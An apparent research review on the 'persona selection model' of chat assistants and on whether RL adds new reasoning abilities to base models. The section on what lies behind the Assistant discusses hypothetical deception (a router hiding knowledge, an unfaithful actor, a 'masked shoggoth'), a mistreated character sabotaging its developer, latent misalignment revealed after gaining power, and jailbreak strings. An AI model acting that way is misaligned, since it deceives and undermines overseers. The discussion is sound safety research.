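They explicitly do not claim that the character explains everything a chat model does, that the network always stays in character, or that it portrays the character well. They also don't rule out new abilities. No character in the pretraining data knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the network must learn the format in post-training, and it also learns that the Assistant knows it. The account is therefore compatible with a good deal of new learning, as long as the network still treats the Assistant as a character.

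### Evidence from reused representations

Marks and colleagues rely partly on findings that a network uses the same internal features for the Assistant as for other characters. Sparse autoencoders trained on base models usually transfer to chat models. Marks and colleagues also cite Templeton and colleagues, who found latents in Claude that were active on pretraining text about people being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Adding these latents to the model's activations made the Assistant behave the same way. Other latents that were often active during conversations represented computer-controlled video game characters and chatbots such as Amazon's Alexa, so not all of the characters the Assistant is based on are human.

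Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) found directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, and found that both training data and prompts could move a model along them. If fine-tuning and a prompt act through the same representation, it is reasonable to think of fine-tuning as giving the network lasting information about who is speaking.

*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes detected emotional content as well in base models as in instruction-tuned ones, although post-training had changed how the representations were arranged. The paper presents this as direct support for the persona selection model, but it better supports the more modest claim that representations of emotion come from pretraining. Predicting novels and forum posts requires these representations, and a network could have them whether or not it used them to portray the Assistant.

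Marks and colleagues acknowledge that all of this evidence may be biased. Features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned in post-training, so researchers may find mostly inherited features because they can recognise those. Crosscoders have also found latents specific to chat models, and nobody knows whether these extend the Assistant persona or represent something unrelated to characters.

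The way models generalise is a different kind of evidence. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it said that the United States has 38 states. Another model learned from documents that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, it answered in German, even though its training data contained no German answers.

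In the comments on Marks and colleagues' post, one reader objected that such results could have supported the theory whichever way they came out. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so the theory could also have predicted that a model trained on it would stay well-meaning. The calculation above supports this objection when its assumptions change. If the starting probabilities are 70% careful, 29% careless and 1% malicious, and a careless assistant adds a flaw 30% of the time, the same example raises the probability of malice only to about 5%.

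A co-author of the post replied that the code in the original dataset looked too blatant to be accidental, and that no plausible alternative explanation fits the bird names. The critic conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance. That demand is fair because nobody can directly measure the starting probabilities of a real network, and without them the equation is compatible with many outcomes.

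### Mistakes no character would make

Some behaviour doesn't resemble any person in the pretraining data. Models that can solve much harder mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, then reversed itself again. Researchers have found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests, and it is hard to see why these strings would change anyone's view of the Assistant's character.

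Marks and colleagues compare these cases to a novel in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong or may not have known the right answer, but in either case is still writing a character. They suggest that the network is likewise still portraying the Assistant, but inaccurately, because it lacks an ability, has learned contradictory things about the character, or receives an input that disrupts its processing.

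Each explanation is plausible, but together they make the theory difficult to refute, since a failed portrayal can explain almost any strange answer. Independent evidence of what the network represents would help test the theory. The failed-portrayal explanation would be more convincing if the network represented the Assistant as knowing the right answer even when the network produced the wrong one.

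### What could lie behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour comes from the Assistant character, and they describe a range of views on what is left of the pretrained system. At one extreme is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, in which the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only to further them. At the other is the "operating system" view, in which the network only simulates the Assistant and any aims belong to the character.

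| View | What lies behind the Assistant | What remains of the pretrained system |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | No other aims, though post-training may add filters | A simulator, adjusted to portray the Assistant |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which character answers | A store of characters |
| Actor | Another humanlike character who plays the Assistant | A simulator of one character playing another |
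| Narrative | A story that may turn out badly for the Assistant | A simulator of whole stories |
| Masked shoggoth | An agent with aims unlike any character's | A set of roles that the agent can use |

On the router view, a chat model could deceive people even if none of its characters is deceptive. Suppose a network can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever those Games come up. If it switched, the system as a whole would be hiding information it has, but someone who examined the characters for dishonesty would find none because Bob would be telling the truth.

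On the actor view, understanding the Assistant is still enough to predict the model if the hidden character performs faithfully, keeping its own aims out of the performance. An unfaithful actor might alter the performance to get what it wants. The narrative view needs no hidden character, but a story about a helpful assistant might still follow a plot in which the assistant is slowly corrupted without ever intending it.

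The shoggoth view is the least specific about the network's aims. *Hopeful hypothesis the persona jukebox* criticises the shoggoth image as very vague about what is behind the mask, and proposes a jukebox instead. It is also unclear when the agent would have appeared. Marks and colleagues mostly consider aims that could arise in post-training, and set aside the view, held by a few people, that a base model is already an agent that makes predictions for its own purposes.

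When prompted with "Please write me a poem about cats" without the chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the sentence as part of a code notebook and continued with lines of metadata. Marks and colleagues say this is typical, and that outside conversations, chat models usually show no more sign of coherent goals than base models do. This counts against a strong shoggoth view, though an agent that acts only in some situations could produce the same text.

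The other observation counts against a pure simulator. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to solve a simple probability problem if a coin landed heads, or to write a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude had to continue the user's text rather than answer it. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it generally favoured whichever result led to the task the Assistant preferred. The base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

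A simulator of users and coins should have no preference here. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network has acquired the Assistant's preferences, and supporters of the operating system view can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text. Or post-training may have taught the network to avoid leading into harmful content in any format. Claude also changed the subject every time it had to continue a plain document of instructions for making anthrax. Marks and colleagues agree that tests like these don't settle the matter, and outside researchers can't repeat the comparison because Anthropic has not released the base model.

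### Treating the Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues argue that people can sensibly reason about the Assistant's beliefs and preferences, as they would for a character in a novel, even if it would be a mistake to attribute these to the network. They apply the same reasoning to training. If developers want a model to keep its instructions confidential, they could train it to say that it has none or that it can't share them. The first answer is a lie, so training on it may teach the network that the Assistant is the sort of character who lies.

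Marks and colleagues make a similar argument about emotions and welfare. A network trained on human text may portray the Assistant as having feelings and deserving moral consideration. If developers train the Assistant to deny this, the network may learn to represent it as still believing this but having to hide it, and may portray it as resentful. Marks and colleagues consider it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have experiences. They recommend generally treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because a character who feels mistreated might sabotage its developer. This recommendation applies to the Assistant rather than to the network that simulates it.

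They also recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, since much fiction offers poor role models. If the theory is right, developers can monitor the Assistant for familiar traits such as deception or resentment, using features that the network learned from human examples. Lu and colleagues add that developers must keep a model in character as well as give it a good character. These measures would do less to make a model safe if a router or a separate agent controlled part of its behaviour.

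### Whether the character survives more training

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect that characters explain most of what current chat models do. Post-training may add little that is new, and a network that can already portray many goal-directed people can easily reuse that ability to behave like an assistant. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different purposes in different animals. But they expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more post-training. Networks trained by reinforcement learning alone have mastered chess and Go without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a character.

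*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), develops this criticism. Its author accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current systems but considers it incomplete. A model that reasons step by step has to propose answers, avoid repeating itself, compare the results and decide when to stop. The machinery for this has little to do with which character the model is playing, although the character may influence which answers it proposes and picks. The author also points out that pretraining data contains no examples of a real superintelligence, so a network trained to that level would have to extrapolate the Assistant beyond any character it has read about, and might do so in ways people don't want.

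A commenter on the essay replied that traits strengthened throughout training would probably persist as a model became more capable, because the model would not suddenly have to guess what a superintelligence is like. On this view, the greater danger is a character that was misaligned all along and shows it only after gaining power. Another commenter noted that humans who became far more intelligent would have no example to follow either.

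A reader of Marks and colleagues' post raised a different problem, citing the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, in which reinforcement learning gradually distorts the Assistant instead of replacing it. The reader thinks the distinction between the character and the network no longer holds at that stage, because the network is no longer mainly a text predictor. One co-author asked whether the result would be like a mammal's forelimb, which descends from an ancestral structure but may look nothing like it. In that case, researchers could trace the Assistant back to pretraining but could not predict its behaviour from any character found there. Marks and colleagues write that the persona selection model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but they base this on intuition rather than measurement.

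## Reinforcement learning for reasoning and agent tasks

Long reinforcement learning (RL) runs are the hardest case for the view that post-training changes little, because they can raise a model's scores so much. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL raised a 7-billion-parameter base model's score on 500 mathematics problems from 34.5% to 76.3%. The model may have gained new reasoning abilities, or it may now do reliably what it previously did only occasionally. RL's sparse weight updates are consistent with both explanations, so researchers have tested base models by giving them many attempts at each problem and by steering their internal computations. In mathematics, most results point to greater reliability. In tasks with many steps, trained models solve problems that their starting models rarely or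 never solve in a realistic number of attempts, which makes it hard to distinguish greater reliability from a new ability.

### Giving a model many attempts

The dispute concerns RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores each of the model's answers 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An ordinary test gives the model one attempt per problem. Pass@*k* is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

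If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With a 2% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>, or about 87%. Someone who ran the model only once would almost always see it fail, and might wrongly conclude that it could not solve the problem.

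Researchers don't know *p*, so they sample *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones and compute the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* include at least one correct answer. This chance is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If one of four answers is correct, the estimated pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@*k* for large *k*. Suppose a base model solves one problem 10% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 90% and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve 93% of the problems on average, while the trained model would solve only half.

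### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL. The starting models were base models for mathematics, but had already had some post-training for the other tasks. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

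The problems the two models solved also overlapped heavily. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with repeated attempts. Its RL version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not.

The table shows what happened as Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for longer on 2,000 competition problems.

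| RL steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, the model mainly improved on the problems it was training on, while the share of new problems it could solve in 256 attempts fell by more than 4 percentage points. However, on the set of 500 problems, models trained with six different RL algorithms all scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%). These experiments give stronger evidence that RL did little to expand the range of problems the model could solve than that it narrowed that range.

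The way RL assigns credit helps explain why it adds so little. In GRPO, the algorithm behind most of these models, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Training then weights answer *i* by *A*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*r*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean)/(standard deviation), where *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and each wrong answer gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only a 15% chance of getting at least one right answer in a group of eight. If its chance per attempt is 0.01%, the group's chance is 0.08%. RL therefore mostly strengthens solutions that the model already finds fairly often.

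This would also make the results depend on the base model. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) cites work by Gandhi and colleagues in which RL produced large gains in a Qwen model but only marginal ones in a Llama model.

### Guesses and rare paths

With enough attempts, a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 AIME problems because the base model occasionally got them right without any reasoning, and it still caught up with the RL-trained model on the rest. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest remaining problems. It had reached the right answer on seven of these. Excluding one ambiguous case, it had at least one valid solution for five of the other six.

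In one of the solutions they print as correct, the base model had to find how many residents of a town own all four of a set of items. It first calculated a negative number, wrote that there must be an error, and tried twice more before reaching the right answer, 73. This shows that a base model can backtrack without any RL. But its last calculation uses 1,924 for a sum that comes to 2,024 and then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the answer is right only because the two mistakes cancel.

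Yue and colleagues also claim that all the reasoning paths of the trained models already exist in the base models. Their evidence is that the trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probabilities to most of a text's tokens. This test used only two problems, and an average can hide a few unlikely choices. Suppose the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the other ten a probability of 0.01. The perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, yet the base model would make all ten unlikely choices only once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. Something similar could happen in practice, because the Qwen Pilot Team found that a few dozen tokens per answer accounted for the whole gain from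 RL in one model.

Their distillation results are more convincing because they show that pass@*k* can detect when training has widened the range of problems a model can solve. In distillation, a model learns by SFT from the written reasoning of a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested.

### Later tests of reach

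*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some studies report that pass@*k* falls during RL, while others report that it rises. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from RL training, concludes that RL finds essentially no problems a model couldn't already solve. In its test of Qwen3-14B, single-attempt accuracy rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. That fall is equivalent to solving 19 problems out of 30 instead of 20, so it is weak evidence that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

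*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints saved during pretraining and found that both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on school mathematics. The paper interprets this as expanding what the model can do. However, 32 attempts would often miss a rare solution, since one with a 2% chance per attempt has only a 48% chance of appearing at least once. Checkpoints with higher pass@*k* before RL generally did better after it, as expected if RL builds on solutions the model can already find.

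Yue and colleagues suggested that RL might add more if models could act in an environment and respond to the results, instead of writing a single answer. Several 2026 experiments support this. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained several small models on multi-turn tasks, including a grid game and coding. The trained models continued to outperform their starting models as the number of attempts grew, and this held for three RL algorithms.

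*KARL* (2026) reports a similar result for GLM 4.5 Air, trained as an agent for knowledge tasks. After three rounds of RL, its best result in two attempts was better on average than the starting model's best in 16. Before training, the researchers removed every problem the starting model solved in all or none of 16 attempts. They report that the trained model's gains extended to these problems, so it had not simply memorised their solutions.

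These results are hard to reconcile with pure sharpening, but sixteen attempts are too few to show that the starting model could never solve a problem. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt would fail all sixteen 72% of the time. Some of the starting models had also already had extensive post-training, so these comparisons measure what further RL adds rather than the total change from the pretrained model.

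Better reliability is especially hard to distinguish from new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any practical pass@*k* test to find a solution. If training raises the success rate at each step to 95%, the model will complete the task 36% of the time. Users will see this as a new ability, even though the model has learned no new step.

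RL that rewards only success could hardly produce this improvement by training on the full task, because the model would almost never succeed. Training could instead start with five-step tasks, which the model would complete 3% of the time, and then move to longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also cites evidence that models can learn new skills through RL by combining old ones. If so, Yue and colleagues' results may reflect the short, single-answer training they studied more than a general limit of RL.

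### Steering a base model to reason

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, combined a base model with its trained version to test whether the two reason in the same way, which counting correct answers cannot show. The base model wrote the answer, and signals from the reasoning model determined which kind of reasoning step it took and when.

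The researchers first trained very small sparse autoencoders on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence of its answers. The autoencoders they selected had 5 to 15 latents, each meant to capture one kind of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then learned a vector to add to the base model's activations about 37% of the way through its layers. They optimised these vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token where the two models disagreed.

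When the hybrid generates an answer, both models predict each token. If they agree, the hybrid uses that token. If they disagree, the autoencoder uses the reasoning model's activations to select a type of step, and the matching vector steers the base model's choice of token. A small neural network sets the steering strength.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and its RL version the hybrid closed. For example, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, its RL version 97.2% and the hybrid 95.5%, so the hybrid closed about 94% of the gap. The table gives this share for seven of the nine pairs they tested. A negative figure means the hybrid did worse than the base model.

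| Reasoning model | Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | RL | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | RL | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | RL | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | RL | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
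| QwQ-32B | SFT, then RL | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |

The hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average for the four RL models, and about 11% for the five distilled models, which had learned from examples of reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation changes the mechanisms or adds new ones. This fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation extends the range of problems a model can solve and RL mostly doesn't.

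The 76% average overstates the recovery for the larger RL models, whose hybrids recovered only about half to 60% of the gap on the harder problems. The two smallest models raise the average, but they had less to recover. RL raised the 0.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH500 by only about 9 points, compared with nearly 35 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. The unrecovered part of the gap could come from new computation or from old computation that a handful of fixed vectors cannot control.

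Control experiments by Venhoff and colleagues on the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter RL pairs support the claim that the vectors matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500 in these pairs. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the hybrid worse than the base model. Steering at random positions also lowered performance, although the larger hybrid still recovered 28% of the gap.

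The reasoning model still contributes a lot to the hybrid. It processes the whole answer so far and identifies every place where it would have produced something different from the base model. The hybrids for the RL models were steered at only about 5% to 12% of tokens, but these are the places where the two models diverge. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors cannot contain the answers. That seems right, but successful reasoning may depend largely on where to depart from the base model's output, and the reasoning model determines those places. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the base model can carry out many of the steps, and weaker evidence that RL adds only a simple rule for choosing them.

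Better formatting may also explain part of the recovered gap. Yue and colleagues observed that base models often write badly formatted or nonsensical answers when the prompt contains no worked examples, and vectors trained to imitate a reasoning model could correct that. All four RL models come from one series built on Qwen2.5, so the result may not extend to other base models. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that the poor recovery for distilled models could mean that their method failed to find the right vectors.

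### A backtracking direction that only the trained model uses

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. A model backtracks when it abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the distilled 8-billion-parameter model in the table, for which Venhoff and colleagues recovered almost nothing.

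Ward and colleagues collected 300 of the distilled model's reasoning traces and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same text. They averaged its layer-10 activations from shortly before the backtracking and subtracted the average over the full traces. The most effective positions were 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the preceding sentence.

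Adding this base-model direction to the distilled model's activations made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction computed from the distilled model worked about equally well, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. At layer 10, the base-model direction did not directly raise the output scores of words such as "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that the distilled model has learned to act on.

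This is a clear example of fine-tuning giving an existing representation a new effect. The base model had the representation but lacked the later processing that turns it into backtracking, which helps explain why steering the base model failed for this pair.

The direction is only part of the mechanism. It was active throughout the reasoning traces, including places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Even random noise made the distilled model write "Wait" somewhat more often, though much less than the direction did. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model combines several such signals. They tested one model, which learned by distillation, so their experiment doesn't show that RL reuses directions in the same way.

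### Base models that score zero as agents

The evidence that looks strongest against the thin view comes from agent benchmarks. *CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks that require an agent to reuse something a tool returned, such as a web address that expires after a few seconds and stops working if a single character changes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 77.8% of the time. All ten models listed as base models scored 0%, while the post-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B scored 56.6%. The researchers conclude that models acquire this capability in post-training.

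An appendix gives a simpler explanation for the base models' scores of zero. Every task requires tool calls, but base models have no chat template and no format for calling tools. They wrote text without calling any tools, so they never reached the part the benchmark is meant to measure. Their scores cannot show whether they could have copied an address exactly or used it in time.

Post-training doesn't guarantee success either. The results include post-trained versions of the same size for nine base models, and four of the nine have one that also scored 0%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0% too, despite its training in reasoning. The post-trained Qwen3.5-4B could call tools correctly but stopped after one or two failed attempts. Persisting after an error is a better candidate for something post-training adds, though a larger base model might also do it once it could follow the format.

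A fairer test would first teach a base model the tool-call format with a few hundred examples that contain none of the skills being tested, much as Gupta and colleagues did with the chat format in their study of sycophancy. If the base model then handled expiring addresses well, post-training would mainly have taught it the format it needed to attempt the task. If it still failed, there would be much stronger evidence that post-training had added a new ability.

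Chan and colleagues point out that even when the format is not a problem, a base model's wrong answer may not be a failed attempt at a right one. They cite a known circuit that finds the names in a passage, suppresses any that have already occurred twice and outputs the one that remains. Such a circuit would correctly complete "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C", but it would also output "C" after "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are", where that conclusion is invalid. A correct answer among hundreds of attempts may therefore come from a pattern that has little to do with reasoning, which weakens the evidence from base models' successes. Reading the solutions, as Yue and colleagues did, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

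The GPT-5 results avoid the format problem because all the models can call tools. GPT-5 succeeded 70.7% of the time, GPT-5.1 48.5% and GPT-5.2 about 75%. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that these models share one pretrained base and differ only in later training. Much of GPT-5.1's decline came from submitting wrong or altered values. Post-training can therefore greatly change an agent's reliability even when pretraining stays the same. But since the next update restored the score, the change looks more like a shift in behavior than the loss and recovery of an ability.

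### What compute and access can settle

The share of training compute used for RL is a poor measure of how much RL adds. Much of that compute goes into generating answers, and a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per answer. In Yue and colleagues' longest run, the model wrote 8 answers to each of 128 problems at every step. The rewards for all 460,800 answers over 450 steps contain at most about 58 kilobytes of information. A run that used far more compute could still receive only a modest amount of information from its rewards.

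RL can build complex skills even when each attempt provides little information, as its success in Go shows. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible actions to explore than a Go program, and that pretraining both guides and confines its search. They leave to future work the question of how far longer training can overcome this.

Outside researchers cannot settle the question for closed frontier models, because the developers do not release the base weights. Without those weights, researchers cannot measure the base model's pass@*k*, steer it with signals from the released model or give it a few hundred examples of a tool-call format. Wang and colleagues also could not test the base versions of some open models, including Gemma 4 and the larger Qwen3.5 models, because the developers had not published them. The direct comparisons of pretrained models before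 and after RL described here therefore stop at 32 billion parameters, and they may not show what much longer RL does to a larger model.
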